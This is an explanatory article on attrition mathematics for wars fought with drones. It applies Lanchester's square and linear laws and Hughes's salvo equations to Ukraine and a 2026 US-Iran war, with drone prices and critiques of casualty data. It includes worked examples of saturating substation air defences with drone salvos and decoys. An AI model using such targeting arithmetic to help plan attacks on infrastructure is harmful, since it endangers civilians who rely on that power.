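# Attrition mathematics for wars between human forces and mass-produced autonomous systems

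## What attrition models count, and what changes when the losses are machines

Attrition is the gradual wearing down of an armed force through losses of people, equipment and supplies. Attrition models are equations that track the losses of two opposing forces and estimate which will run out first. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote the best-known ones in 1916, when nearly every weapon had people beside it or inside it. In the war in Ukraine and the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, many of the daily losses are cheap machines that fly into a target and explode. This raises the question of which side runs out first when one loses soldiers and the other loses machines it can replace within a week.

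In January 2026 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, called about 50,000 Russian losses a month the "optimal level", because Russia would then lose more people than it could replace. Zelensky expected drones to inflict most of those losses, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026).

### Stocks, flows and ratios

A stock is what a side has at a given moment, and a flow is what it gains or loses per day. In an invented example, an army has 10,000 soldiers at the front and each day loses 40 and receives 30 recruits. Its opponent has 2,000 machines and each day loses 200 and receives 220 from its factories. The replacement rates are therefore 30 soldiers and 220 machines a day. If these rates of loss and replacement hold for thirty days, the army shrinks to 9,700 soldiers and the machine fleet grows to 2,600.

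The attrition coefficient is the number of enemy units that one unit destroys per unit of time. Here 2,000 machines put 40 soldiers out of action each day, so the coefficient is 40 / 2,000 = 0.02 soldiers per machine per day. The loss-exchange ratio divides one side's losses by the other's, which here gives 200 / 40, or five machines for every soldier. Because this ratio leaves out replacement, it makes the machine side appear to be losing badly even though that side is growing.

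Lanchester's equations, in their basic form, also set a force's rate of loss equal to the damage its opponent inflicts. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) presents them this way for two isolated armies without reinforcements. Even before factory production is considered, the equations fit expendable machines badly, because these machines are destroyed by their own use. Of the 200 machines in the example, the enemy may have shot down 120, while the other 80 exploded on or near their targets. Those 80 are closer to spent ammunition than to casualties, since the side that launched them could have kept them by not launching them.

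Lanchester's laws also treat effectiveness as a fixed coefficient. Kasapoğlu points out in *Ukraine's Drone War*, a report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that a drone's effectiveness varies with the pilot's skill, the enemy's jamming, the software, the terrain and other factors. Weather can also reduce it sharply. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews, describes a Russian vehicle column that attacked Pokrovsk in November 2025. Ukrainian drones would normally have destroyed it, but fog had blinded them for several days. New equipment can raise the coefficient. In March 2024 a Ukrainian specialist documented Russian drones controlled through an optical fibre, which cannot be jammed, instead of a radio link. A coefficient such as 0.02 is therefore an average over conditions that may change within a month.

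### The machines and their prices

An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small drone that a pilot steers into a target while watching through its camera. *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (Koval, 2026) puts a Ukrainian ten-inch model at 10,000 to 35,000 hryvnias, or roughly $230 to $800. Valerii Zarubin, a manufacturer Koval interviewed, makes one for about $360. Larger models cost up to 60,000 hryvnias, or nearly $1,400, according to razomua.media's *Cost as a Strategic Tool*. An American ten-inch drone costs around $5,000. Zarubin attributes the gap to parts from outside China, slow approvals and much higher profit margins.

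One-way attack drones fly hundreds of kilometres or more to a target and explode there. The best known is Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2. Its exact cost is not publicly known. *Shahed-131 and 136*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives $20,000 to $50,000. UNITED24 Media's *From 300K to 70K* cites leaked documents that put the price Russia paid in 2022 at over $370,000 each, and a Ukrainian military intelligence estimate of about $70,000 for current Russian production. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* uses $35,000, halfway between the lowest estimate and the commonly cited $50,000. Any result that depends on a Shahed's price can therefore change by a factor of two or more. Russia's newer jet-powered Gerans cost several times as much, according to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote'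 to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026).

Ukraine's long-range drones have similar prices. LB.ua's *How is a drone's price calculated?* (2026) lists one with a range of 600 kilometres at $25,000 to $30,000, and the FP-1, which flies at least 1,600 kilometres, at $55,000 to $75,000. According to the article, such a price covers parts, labour, overheads and a profit of up to 25 per cent. Ukrainian law does not let manufacturers list research and development as a cost, so they include it in the price in other ways.

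Interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in flight, cost between $1,000 and $5,000 in Molloy's account. Ground robots are uncrewed land vehicles for supply, evacuation or combat. The maker of the Ukrainian Termit gives an average price of about $12,000, which varies with radios and batteries, according to Defence Blog's *What Ukraine’s drones really cost*. Some ground robots carry an explosive charge into a Russian position and are destroyed when it detonates, but most haul supplies or wounded soldiers and are meant to be reused. So are the heavy supply drones, which cost around $20,000 each and make several trips in a night. Losing a reusable machine is a loss in the ordinary sense, unlike expending an FPV drone on its target.

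### How much the machine does alone

People use the word "autonomous" for machines that rely on their operators to very different degrees. Kasapoğlu stresses that in most cases a person still flies or supervises the drone, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, likewise describes most drones in Ukraine as remotely flown by a human pilot. A drone controlled from far behind the front still has a human pilot. In March 2026 Ukrainian pilots made the first confirmed long-distance interceptions of Shaheds, and by April Ukraine's defence minister was promising control from hundreds or thousands of kilometres away.

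A growing number of drones guide themselves on the final approach. A person picks the target and sends the drone towards it, and onboard software completes the attack, even if jamming cuts the link. Ukraine's interceptors against the older Gerans used cameras and small computers at the end of the flight, and Meduza writes that operators only had to launch them towards the target. This matters for an attrition model because more drones hit and each operator needs less skill. Full autonomy is further off. One of Molloy's interviewees, whose brigade uses 14 different interceptors, said that every producer is working on it "but they are not there yet".

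A few drones appear to choose targets themselves. The clearest example is Russia's V2U, whose technical details Ukrainian military intelligence released in 2025. Kasapoğlu writes that it seems designed to pick targets with onboard artificial intelligence, and treats it as an exception. LB.ua describes a similar ability in Ukrainian mid-range strike drones, which can scan the terrain at the end of their flight and identify targets on their own. The distinction between this and last-stretch guidance is narrow, and depends on whether a person had already chosen a particular target or only an area to search.

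Long-range drones are hard to place on this scale. The first Gerans flew a preprogrammed route to coordinates that a person had set before launch, so they didn't select their own targets, but nobody could steer them in flight either. By early 2026, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, Gerans of every series carried radio modems that pass signals from drone to drone, and an operator could watch live video and redirect the aircraft in flight. The more advanced Gerans are therefore under closer human control than the first ones were. Iran's drones in the 2026 war mostly followed programmed paths, like the early Gerans.

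### The people behind the machines

The armies in these wars still need people to operate and support their machines. Ukrainian intelligence counted 80,000 Russian soldiers in drone units at the start of 2026 and reported plans for 165,000 by the end of the year, according to Forces News (2026). The Kyiv Independent's *'Online Killboard'* reports that when Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the separate branch for drones, set out to recruit 15,000 people, only half of the posts were combat roles. A drone force also needs mechanics, radar crews, drivers and programmers.

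These people are targets. Ukraine awards its units points for each confirmed hit, and the units exchange the points for equipment. Hitting an enemy drone pilot earns twice as many points as hitting an infantryman. The analyst Michael Kofman said on a podcast that most of the fighting is now between drone units, each trying to push the other out. So the side that seems to lose only machines also depends on a smaller stock of people, and a skilled pilot takes far longer to replace than a quadcopter.

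Infantry has not disappeared either. Molloy writes that a flying drone cannot hold ground, so a person, or at least a vehicle or robot on the ground, has to occupy it. But holding a line can take few people. Kasapoğlu estimates that 64 to 96 soldiers per mile hold Ukraine's most forward line, in positions of two or three, compared with about 3,500 per mile on the German side of the Western Front in 1915.

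Factories recruit from the same population as the army. Zarubin describes production spread over dozens of small sites with 30 to 50 workers each, because one large plant would be a target for missiles, and finds staff increasingly hard to hire. LB.ua reports that smaller Ukrainian firms struggle to protect enough of their employees from mobilisation, so the factory and the army may need the same person. Most parts come from China, and Zarubin puts the time from order to delivery at up to six months. A factory can therefore replace this week's losses "next week", as the opening question puts it, only if the motors and batteries were ordered months earlier.

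A usable model therefore needs at least two stocks on each side, one of people and one of machines, and must account for how adding machines draws down the stock of people.

### How far to trust the figures

Nearly every number about these stocks and flows comes from someone with a stake in the war. PBS's *Report warns combined casualties in Russia's war on Ukraine* notes that neither Moscow nor Kyiv gives timely data on its own military losses, and that each plays up the other's. Russia's last official death toll, 5,937, dates from September 2022 and is too old to use. Zelensky put Ukraine's dead at 55,000 in February 2026, according to TRT World's *Russia-Ukraine war enters its 5th year, but death toll still remains disputed*. CSIS estimates up to 325,000 Russian and up to 140,000 Ukrainian deaths by the end of 2025, which puts Zelensky's figure well under half of CSIS's upper estimate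 for Ukraine.

Loss figures are confusing partly because "losses" can include the wounded as well as the dead. When Zelensky announced that drones had "eliminated" 30,272 Russians in July 2026, the number covered both killed and badly wounded, according to Washington Examiner's *Ukrainian drones seriously injured or killed more than 30,000 front-line Russian troops*. A model that subtracts a wounded soldier but doesn't add him back when he returns from hospital two months later makes the army shrink too fast. Meduza's *Western analysts say Russia is losing 50,000 soldiers a month* (2026) therefore counts only the dead and those too severely wounded to serve again, giving about 27,000 a month, a little over half of Zelensky's target.

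Outside estimates also have faults. Many multiply the confirmed deaths on a list by a factor from earlier years, although the same Meduza article argues that the Russian state now manipulates the database behind the list. Even the better lists are incomplete. Meduza's *Russia’s military losses in Ukraine surpass any major power since WWII* (2026) estimates that they name only 50 to 60 per cent of Russia's dead. When the conflict monitor ACLED cannot confirm a Russian claim of, for example, 150 or 300 Ukrainian dead, it records 10 instead, according to Euromaidan Press' *ACLED reveals how Russia lies about Ukrainian army losses*. This is a sensible guard against false trends, but any total of ACLED's entries will include these substituted figures.

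Ukraine's drone claims are somewhat more reliable because each one needs at least two supporting videos, but errors remain. Yurii Butusov's *Destruction rating* examined a brigade that had claimed the most targets in its area in December 2024. The brigade had recorded some soldiers several times, and had also claimed two four-man assault groups whose deaths the video did not show and an undamaged armoured vehicle. A later check took 300 points off its score. Hits can also be missed. NV's *Ukraine gamifies war with drone kill points* quotes a pilot whose hits often go unrecorded because the camera feed cuts out just before impact or the observing drone is busy elsewhere.

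The points system adds a less obvious distortion. A soldier told The Kyiv Independent that hitting infantry once earned so few points that some crews waited for vehicles instead. In autumn 2025 the government doubled the reward for killing or seriously wounding a soldier. A rise in claimed infantry hits after that may mean that drones became more effective, or that crews targeted infantry more often and took more care to film the hits.

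Production figures are no better. Molloy reports 4.5 million Ukrainian FPV drones for 2025, while Just Security, an American law and policy journal, gives about 3 million. *The Tragedy of Productivity* cites 4.5 million as a forecast for drones in general, so the forecast may later have been reported as actual output. Molloy also puts Ukraine's consumption in 2025 at a little over 200,000 a month, or about 2.4 million for the year, which fits the lower figure better unless Ukraine was building up large stocks. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) gives a figure of more than 8 million a year, but this is what the factories could make, and a replacement rate can include only the drones that reach a crew.

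## Lanchester's square and linear laws, and which of them fits drones

Lanchester set out his equations in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) notes that he meant them for air combat but first applied them to Nelson's tactics at Trafalgar. M. Osipov, a surveyor in the Russian army, had independently published similar equations in 1915, working from the records of past battles rather than from simple assumptions about how fighting works, as Lanchester did. Lanchester's main result is that the value of a numerical advantage depends on whether each side can aim at individual enemies.

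### Aimed fire: the square law

Let H be the number of soldiers and M the number of machines. Each machine puts m soldiers out of action per day, and each soldier destroys h machines per day. Suppose for now that the machines survive their own attacks, like armed ground robots that people steer by radio. If everyone can see a target and aim at it, the daily changes are

dH/dt = −mM

dM/dt = −hH

Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it, and its own size makes no difference. To see who wins, multiply the first equation by 2hH and the second by 2mM. The left-hand sides become the rates of change of hH² and mM², and both right-hand sides become −2hmHM. The two quantities therefore fall at the same rate, and the difference between them never changes:

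mM² − hH² = constant

If the difference mM² − hH² is positive at the start, only the number of soldiers can reach zero. MacKay calls mM² and hH² the fighting strengths of the two sides. Strength is proportional to effectiveness but to the square of numbers, because an extra machine adds fire and also gives the enemy one more target to destroy.

Suppose 1,000 soldiers with h = 0.04 fight machines that are a quarter as effective, with m = 0.01. The soldiers' strength is 0.04 × 1,000² = 40,000. Matching it takes 2,000 machines (0.01 × 2,000² = 40,000), so a fleet with a quarter of the effectiveness needs only twice the numbers. A fleet of 3,000 machines has a strength of 90,000. When the last soldier falls, after roughly 40 days, it has 50,000 left, which corresponds to about 2,236 machines. The fleet loses more than the army on the first day, 40 machines to 30 soldiers, but over the whole fight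 it loses only about 764 machines to the army's 1,000 soldiers.

Planners sometimes convert everything into one unit before comparing forces. MacKay explains that this is wrong under the square law, using the example of 20 tanks counted as 30 soldiers each and added to 1,000 troops to get 1,600 units. Under that law, 2,000 machines that are each a quarter as effective as a soldier draw with 1,000 soldiers, but this method would count them as 500 soldiers and predict that they lose badly.

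The machines also have to fight at the same time. If the 3,000 arrive as three separate waves of 1,000, each wave has a strength of only 10,000. The soldiers destroy all three and have 500 people left. MacKay shows that a force that fights in N equal parts, one after another, has its strength divided by N. An army of many weak machines therefore needs enough operators and radio channels to use them together.

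Most armies have a breakpoint at which they withdraw or surrender, as Das notes in *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations*. Suppose the soldiers withdraw after losing 300 of their 1,000, while the other side's commander is willing to lose every machine. The fleet then only has to reduce the soldiers' strength from 40,000 to 19,600, which takes about 1,430 machines, almost 600 fewer than the 2,000 needed if the soldiers fought to the end.

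These equations leave out chance, so in principle 2,001 machines beat 1,000 soldiers every time. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* adds random fluctuations to the square law and calculates a probability of winning. It tests the old rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers, and finds that whether the rule holds depends mainly on the two sides' relative effectiveness and on how many losses each will tolerate.

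### Unaimed fire: the linear law

Artillery that fires blindly into a wood hits more soldiers if more soldiers are in the wood. Losses then depend on the number of targets as well as the number of shooters:

dH/dt = −mMH

dM/dt = −hHM

The coefficients now apply to each pair of one shooter and one target, so they are much smaller numbers. Multiplying the first equation by h and the second by m gives the same right-hand side again, and this time the constant quantity is

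mM − hH = constant

Strength is now simply numbers multiplied by effectiveness. Lanchester reached the same result for ancient hand-to-hand combat, in which each soldier could fight only one opponent at a time. If a soldier is still four times as effective as a machine, parity takes 4,000 machines. The outcome for 1,000 soldiers then depends on the law:

| Machines at the start | Square law | Linear law |
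|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | draw | 500 soldiers left |
| 3,000 | 2,236 machines left | 250 soldiers left |
| 4,000 | 3,464 machines left | draw |

With 3,000 machines the two laws give opposite winners, although the forces and their relative effectiveness are the same.

The case for buying many cheap machines is much stronger under the square law than under the linear law. On a fixed budget, halving the price of a machine doubles the number a side can buy, which doubles the side's strength under the linear law and quadruples it under the square law. The Termit ground robot costs about $12,000. A robot at twice that price would have to be twice as effective to be worth buying under the linear law, and four times as effective under the square law.

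The square law can fail even when weapons are aimed, because a drone pilot with perfect aim still has to find someone to aim at. Das, Sati and Gupta (2026), in *Aggregate combat modeling using high-resolution simulation*, use a formula for this. If each of H soldiers has a probability P of being in view and located at a given moment, the chance that a shooter has at least one target is 1 − (1 − P)^H. Multiplying the shooters' fire by this chance gives the army's losses. The chance is close to 1 when soldiers are plentiful, so losses follow the square law, but it falls to about P × H when they are scarce, and losses then follow the linear law.

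This matters in Ukraine because the front is so thinly manned. Suppose P is 1 per cent, an invented figure. Over the German line of 1915, with 3,500 soldiers per mile, a pilot would always have a target. Over a Ukrainian line with 80 per mile, near the middle of Kasapoğlu's estimate, the chance of having one is about 55 per cent, and with 40 per mile it is 33 per cent. Thinning out the line therefore reduces the army's losses even if the number of drones stays the same.

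### Hidden drone crews

Often only one side can see its targets. In 1962 Deitchman extended Lanchester's model to a battle between an army and a guerrilla force, as *Optimization in a non-linear Lanchester-type model involving supply units* (2020) recounts. The guerrillas are hidden and aim at soldiers in the open, who can only fire into the area where they think the guerrillas are. Das calls this the ambush model.

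It suits the crews who fly FPV drones by remote control from cellars and tree lines. Let C be the number of crews and H the exposed soldiers, including those who man the guns. The crews see their targets through the drones' cameras, and the soldiers fire blindly:

dH/dt = −cC

dC/dt = −bHC

Here c is the number of soldiers that one crew puts out of action per day, and b is the blind-fire coefficient for each pair. Multiplying the first equation by 2bH and the second by 2c shows that bH² − 2cC stays constant. The exposed army's strength still grows with the square of its numbers, but b is so small that this may not help much.

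Suppose each crew puts 0.2 soldiers out of action per day, and 1,000 soldiers firing blindly at 100 crews destroy four crews per day. Then b is 4 / (1,000 × 100) = 0.00004, bH² is 40, and 100 crews are enough for parity. If the soldiers could aim at the crews and each destroyed 0.04 crews per day, the square law would apply and parity would take about 447 crews. Hiding therefore reduces the number of crews needed by nearly 350. Dispersal reduces it further, because in MacKay's version of the linear law the effectiveness of blind fire is inversely proportional to the area it has to cover. If the crews spread over twice the area, b halves, and 50 crews are enough.

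*Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (2011) uses a similar equation to explain why even a large army struggles to suppress a small force that hides among the population.

The advantage disappears quickly once the other side finds the crews. Later versions of Deitchman's model add intelligence, and *Optimization in a non-linear Lanchester-type model involving supply units* describes it as decisive in a counter-terrorism version. If the soldiers in the example learn enough to aim one shot in ten, their aimed shots destroy four crews per day and their blind shots destroy 3.6, so the crews' losses almost double. Ukraine rewards this kind of search by giving double points for hitting a drone pilot.

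When drone units mainly hunt each other, as Kofman described, both sides are hidden. The linear law applies again, because each side's losses depend on how many enemy crews are searching and how many of its own crews there are to find.

### Machines that are ammunition

In the model so far, a machine keeps shooting until an enemy destroys it, but an FPV drone attacks only once. Counting such drones as M in the square law gives each of them weeks of shooting that it cannot do. It also makes the fleet's losses depend on the number of enemy soldiers, although the fleet would shrink even if the soldiers had no weapons, because each attack uses up a drone.

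A better equation counts launches:

dH/dt = −pL

L is the number of drones launched per day and p is the average number of soldiers that each launch puts out of action. If one launch in ten puts a soldier out of action, 3,000 drones account for 300 soldiers and 6,000 drones for 600. Doubling the number of drones doubles the effect rather than quadrupling it. This resembles the linear law, but here the reason is that each drone can be used only once, however well its pilot aims.

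The square law therefore does not support the idea that thousands of cheap FPV drones have strength that grows with the square of their number. A drone at twice the price must have twice the effect per launch to give the same return on money. The $5,000 American drone is priced at about 14 times Zarubin's $360 one. If one launch in ten of the cheaper drone puts a soldier out of action, the American drone would need to put out about 1.4 soldiers per launch to match it. It could not do that against single soldiers, even if it hit every time. Range, the value of the target and the crew's time could still justify a higher price.

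The crew's time matters because the number of people available usually limits L. If 100 crews each launch two drones per day, they use 200 drones and put 20 soldiers out of action daily, or 0.2 per crew, as in the Deitchman example. At that rate, 3,000 drones last 15 days. If the enemy destroys half the crews, launches fall by half, however many drones are in storage. The crews, with their control stations and antennas, are therefore the drone force's lasting stock, and the drones are their ammunition. A crew's attrition coefficient is its launches per day multiplied by p.

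Greater autonomy changes this calculation in stages. Guidance on the final approach raises p, but the crew still chooses the target and launches the drone. If one crew could supervise several drones, L would also rise. L would depend on supply and launch sites alone only if the drones needed no crew. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Ukraine's stated policy keeps people in control of final decisions, and weapons that identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target without human action had not appeared by the end of 2025. The V2U may have come close, but for the FPV drones of that period, the shooter in the equation is still a crew.

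Reusable machines fall between a soldier and a shell. A drone that drops a bomb and flies home can attack again, and the number of attacks it makes depends on the loss rate. If one in ten is lost on each flight, a drone makes ten flights on average and does the work of ten expendable drones with the same effect per attack. If the enemy's defences improve and half are lost on each flight, the average falls to two. An armed ground robot that holds a position for weeks comes closest to the M of the original equations.

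Neither law covers a large group of drones that arrives all at once and meets a defence able to stop only some of them. Wayne Hughes's salvo equations for missile combat between warships are a better starting point for that case.

### Tests on past battles

The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) observes that Lanchester theory has grown into almost a separate branch of applied mathematics, with relatively little testing of whether losses depend on the size of the forces. The best-known and most favourable test is Engel's *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954), which applied the square law to the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945. Engel had daily figures for American troops landed and lost. He had only the initial and final numbers for the Japanese, but their garrison received no reinforcements and did not withdraw. Engel concluded that the equations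 applied. *Some Comments on Engel's “A Verification of Lanchester's Law”* later corrected some of the data and still found a close fit.

In *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, Stymfal (2022) repeated Engel's test with modern computing power. The model started with 54,000 Americans and 21,500 Japanese, and added 19,000 American reinforcements during the first week. Stymfal measured the fit with R², which is 1 when a model reproduces the data perfectly. Engel's model scored 0.9937, and the best possible fit of the square law scored 0.9944.

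The fitted coefficients imply that a Japanese defender was about five times as effective as an American attacker. The Americans landed about 3.4 times as many troops as the Japanese had, and the square of that ratio, about 11.5, outweighs the defenders' fivefold advantage. But the linear law also scored 0.90, and its coefficients imply that the two sides' soldiers were almost equally effective. An analyst therefore cannot infer the quality of a soldier or a machine from losses alone, because the estimate depends on which law the analyst chose beforehand.

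To compare the laws, Stymfal used a general form that Bracken had proposed in 1995:

dH/dt = −mM^pH^q

with the matching equation for M. The exponent p shows how strongly losses depend on the enemy's numbers, and q how strongly they depend on the army's own. (This p has nothing to do with the effect per launch above.) The square law has p = 1 and q = 0, and the linear law has 1 for both. In the logarithmic law, with p = 0 and q = 1, an army's losses depend only on its own size. Fighting strength grows with numbers to the power 1 + p − q.

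At Iwo Jima the best fit was p = 1.05 and q = 0, almost exactly the square law, but Stymfal found that many other combinations of p and q also scored above 0.99. The attrition coefficient for American losses, which Lanchester treated as constant, fluctuated from day to day and trended downwards.

Other battles fit much worse. In his review, Das reports that Bracken fitted the equations to the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45, but that Fricker reworked the same campaign and concluded that neither the square nor the linear law described it adequately. In *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign* (2005), Hung, Yang and colleagues improved the fit by adding a "tactical factor" and a shift in time. Lucas and Turkes searched through many combinations of exponents and coefficients for the Ardennes and for the 1943 tank battle of Kursk, and Das reports that none of the three standard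 laws fitted the data consistently. In *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models* (1995), Hartley and Helmbold found that no single square law with constant coefficients fitted the data from the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, compared predictions with daily losses, a harder test than Stymfal's comparison with the size of the force, which changes more smoothly. They also predicted each day only from the days before it. The square law scored between 0.57 and 0.93 at Iwo Jima, depending on how many earlier days it used. At Kursk every score was negative, which means that guessing the average daily loss would have worked better. Their own model did better than the square law in all but one comparison. In its simplest form, it predicts that a force will lose the same proportion tomorrow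 as it lost today, without using the enemy's numbers. The model is therefore useful for short-range forecasts, but its performance counts against a theory in which losses depend on the size of the enemy.

The square law also fits data from air combat poorly, although Lanchester had aircraft in mind. *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain* (Johnson and MacKay, 2011) analyses daily flights and losses from 14 August to 30 October 1940. British losses rose with the number of German flights to the power 1.2. German losses rose with the number of German flights to the power 0.9, but under the square law they should have depended on the number of British flights. The ratio of losses did not depend significantly on the ratio of forces. These powers describe daily losses, so they are not comparable with the powers of fighting strength above.

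Tests across many battles point further away from the square law. MacKay cites an analysis by Hartley that suggests p = 0.45 and q = 0.75, so strength grows with numbers only to the power 0.7. If that held in the earlier example, 1,000 soldiers would match roughly 7,200 machines a quarter as effective, compared with 4,000 under the linear law and 2,000 under the square law. *Confirming the Lanchestrian linear-logarithmic model of attrition* uses a large database of battles and also supports a law between the linear and the logarithmic. But its data give only the size of each force before and after the fighting, and many different patterns of losses over time could produce the same figures.

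MacKay is not surprised by the poor fits, because the square law describes constant, indiscriminate fighting by everyone at once, which leaves few people free to keep accurate daily records. Where good records exist, they probably describe a series of smaller engagements. Drone units film much of what they do, so the war in Ukraine may eventually provide better data than any earlier war, if researchers can correct for the false and missing claims.

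### Biddle's objection

The American political scientist Stephen Biddle raises a more basic problem in *Military Power* (2004). He argues that how an army uses its forces matters more than how many it has or how advanced its weapons are. Troops who disperse, use cover and coordinate their movement with suppressing fire can survive weapons that destroy a less skilled army of the same size. A count of soldiers and machines leaves out most of this. The Russian column at Pokrovsk faced the same Ukrainian drones as any other column, but it attacked in fog, which hid it from them.

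Modellers can answer that tactics are already in the equations, because they determine the coefficients and even which law applies. In MacKay's example, a tank force hides at the edge of a wood, where it can aim at an enemy who has to fire blindly in return. This tactical decision changes one half of the equations from the square law to the linear law. MacKay writes that people who teach military tactics still value the models, mainly because they make students think carefully about such conditions. He accepts that fitted exponents vary so much that this type of model is "of little use" for predicting a particular battle.

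This is a reasonable defence of the equations as a way to compare situations, but it makes them less useful for predicting battles. If a coefficient includes terrain, training, weather and tactics, an analyst can always find a value that fits a battle after it has ended, but a planner needs the value beforehand. Das and colleagues write that real combat data are hard to obtain, so analysts usually estimate coefficients from detailed simulations, which contain their own assumptions about tactics.

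Relying on the wrong law can also do harm. The University of York's *How far can mathematical models of war and combat be trusted?* describes how John Warden, a leading American writer on air power, used data from the Second World War and Korea to argue that massed aircraft are disproportionately effective. MacKay later combined those data with data from the Battle of Britain and other campaigns, and the full set did not support the claim. An air force that buys drones because of the square law could repeat this mistake with even less justification, since most of the drones can attack only once.

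## Salvos: waves of drones against a limited defence

Lanchester's equations describe a steady stream of small losses, but in a large attack many drones reach the target area within a short time, and the defender can shoot some of them down on the way. The equations have no term for this interception because bullets can't be shot down. Analysts call weapons that arrive together a salvo, and the share of it that the defence fails to stop is the leakage.

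Most of the attacking drones in this section are Shaheds and Gerans, which fly to targets that people have chosen. People also launch the interceptors that chase them.

### Hughes's equations

The standard model of a salvo comes from Hughes's *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (1995). Wayne Hughes, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, wrote it for two groups of warships that fire missiles at each other at the same moment. If force A fires at force B, the number of B's ships put out of action is

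ΔB = (fA − gB) / w

Here f is offensive power, the number of accurate missiles each A ship fires. Defensive power, g, is the number of missiles each B ship can stop. *Distributed Maritime Operations*, an analysis from the maritime security organisation CIMSEC, includes jamming and decoys in defensive power as well as interceptors. Staying power, w, is the number of hits a B ship can take before it can no longer fight. If the defence can stop more missiles than arrive, the loss is zero. A matching equation gives A's losses. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (1991), Jeffrey Cares, a student of Hughes, called such exchanges pulses of combat power rather than continuous attrition.

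The equation also applies to drones that attack targets on land. Suppose 20 sites launch five drones each at a group of ten electricity substations. Each substation's defenders can stop ten drones, and two hits disable a substation. The salvo is 5 × 20 = 100 drones, the defence can stop 10 × 10 = 100, and the attack does no damage. Two more launch sites raise the salvo to 110, so ten drones get through and disable five substations. With 24 launch sites, the salvo is 120 and disables all ten. The first 10 per cent increase in drones raises the losses from none to half the substations, whereas in the launch equation for FPV drones the same increase raised damage by 10 per cent.

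Small improvements in the defence have equally large effects. If each substation could stop one more drone, the salvo of 110 would cause no losses. Concrete walls that doubled the staying power to four hits would only halve the loss, to 2.5 substations, but they would still help if the defenders were badly placed or out of ammunition. Hughes found that the details of a battle, including poor tactics, affect staying power less than they affect any other quality.

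The number of ships matters most in the model. If each A ship has twice the offensive, defensive and staying power of each B ship, B still draws if it has twice as many ships. This is an argument for many cheap ships or launch sites. It is a weaker argument for many cheap drones, because a drone replaces the missile in the equation and adds only to offensive power.

The model, as set out in Hughes's earlier report *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (1992), assumes that no missile gets through until the defence is saturated, and that every accurate missile after that hits. The model also spreads the missiles evenly over the targets, which may be a poor choice for the attacker. If the substations in the example can defend only themselves, an attacker with 100 drones could send 12 to each of eight substations. Each substation would stop ten drones and be hit by the other two,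 so all eight would go dark, whereas an even spread did no damage. If the defenders can cover each other's substations, the concentrated attack fails too.

The report also shows that superior numbers give less of an advantage when both sides attack in a single salvo. Suppose three aircraft carriers meet two, and each carrier's aircraft can put one enemy carrier out of action. Under the square law, the larger side would win and lose about three-quarters of a carrier. If both sides launch all their aircraft at once, the larger side still wins but loses two carriers, because the smaller side delivers its whole attack before its own carriers are put out of action. The result would also change if one side attacked first, so both sides have a reason to do so.

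The assumption that each air wing puts one carrier out of action roughly fits the four big carrier battles of 1942, which disabled 13 of the 23 carriers that took part. By the Battle of the Marianas in 1944, American fighters and guns were stopping so many aircraft that Hughes had to add the defensive term to get a reasonable fit. Hughes cites a thesis by T. R. Beall showing that simple equations reproduce past naval battles well if the analyst enters who fired, when and how accurately. But nobody has those details before a battle, and Hughes concludes that without them no model, however detailed, could predict the result.

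### How a defence runs out

The defensive term varies with how many interceptors are ready and how quickly crews can reload. Iran's attack on Israel on 13 April 2024 is a well-documented example. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks*, based on interviews with American personnel, describes eight F-15E fighters with eight missiles each and four F-16s with six each. Even if all 88 missiles had hit, they could have stopped fewer than half of the more than 200 drones.

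The jets fired all their missiles within 20 minutes, and other jets took over. The drones were slow enough that a pilot could let some fly past and catch up with them later. Ground defences can be limited to far fewer targets. At the American base at Al Tanf, a launcher held two Coyote interceptors, and the operator had to fire both at the same target. Reloading took about 45 minutes, so one launcher could engage only one drone in an attack shorter than that.

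Decoys make a defence run out of capacity sooner. In a Russian attack on 7 September 2025, slightly more than 400 of the 810 drones were Shaheds, and Russia used the rest to overload the defences, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian interceptor drones neutralize over 150 Russian targets in one night*. Suppose a defence can stop 100 drones and cannot tell decoys from armed drones. It would stop all of a salvo of 100 armed drones, but if 100 decoys flew with them, about 50 of the armed drones would get through.

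Russia sometimes spreads an attack out over time instead of trying to saturate the defences at a single moment. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* describes it sending drones in autumn 2026 in groups of two or three, occasionally four or five, one group after another for several hours. The aim was partly to exhaust the defenders. Hughes's equation fits such an attack only if the groups arrive faster than the defence can reload. Otherwise the attack is closer to steady fire, and the total supply of interceptors matters more than the number ready at any moment.

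### Jet drones over Ukraine

Russia's main long-range drone was at first the propeller-driven Geran-2. Launches grew from about 400 a month around the summer of 2024 to nearly 7,500 in May 2026, according to a researcher quoted in *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (Rushton, 2026). By then Ukraine had cheap interceptor drones and years of practice, and its interception rate peaked at around 95 per cent. At that rate, about 375 of 7,500 drones would get through.

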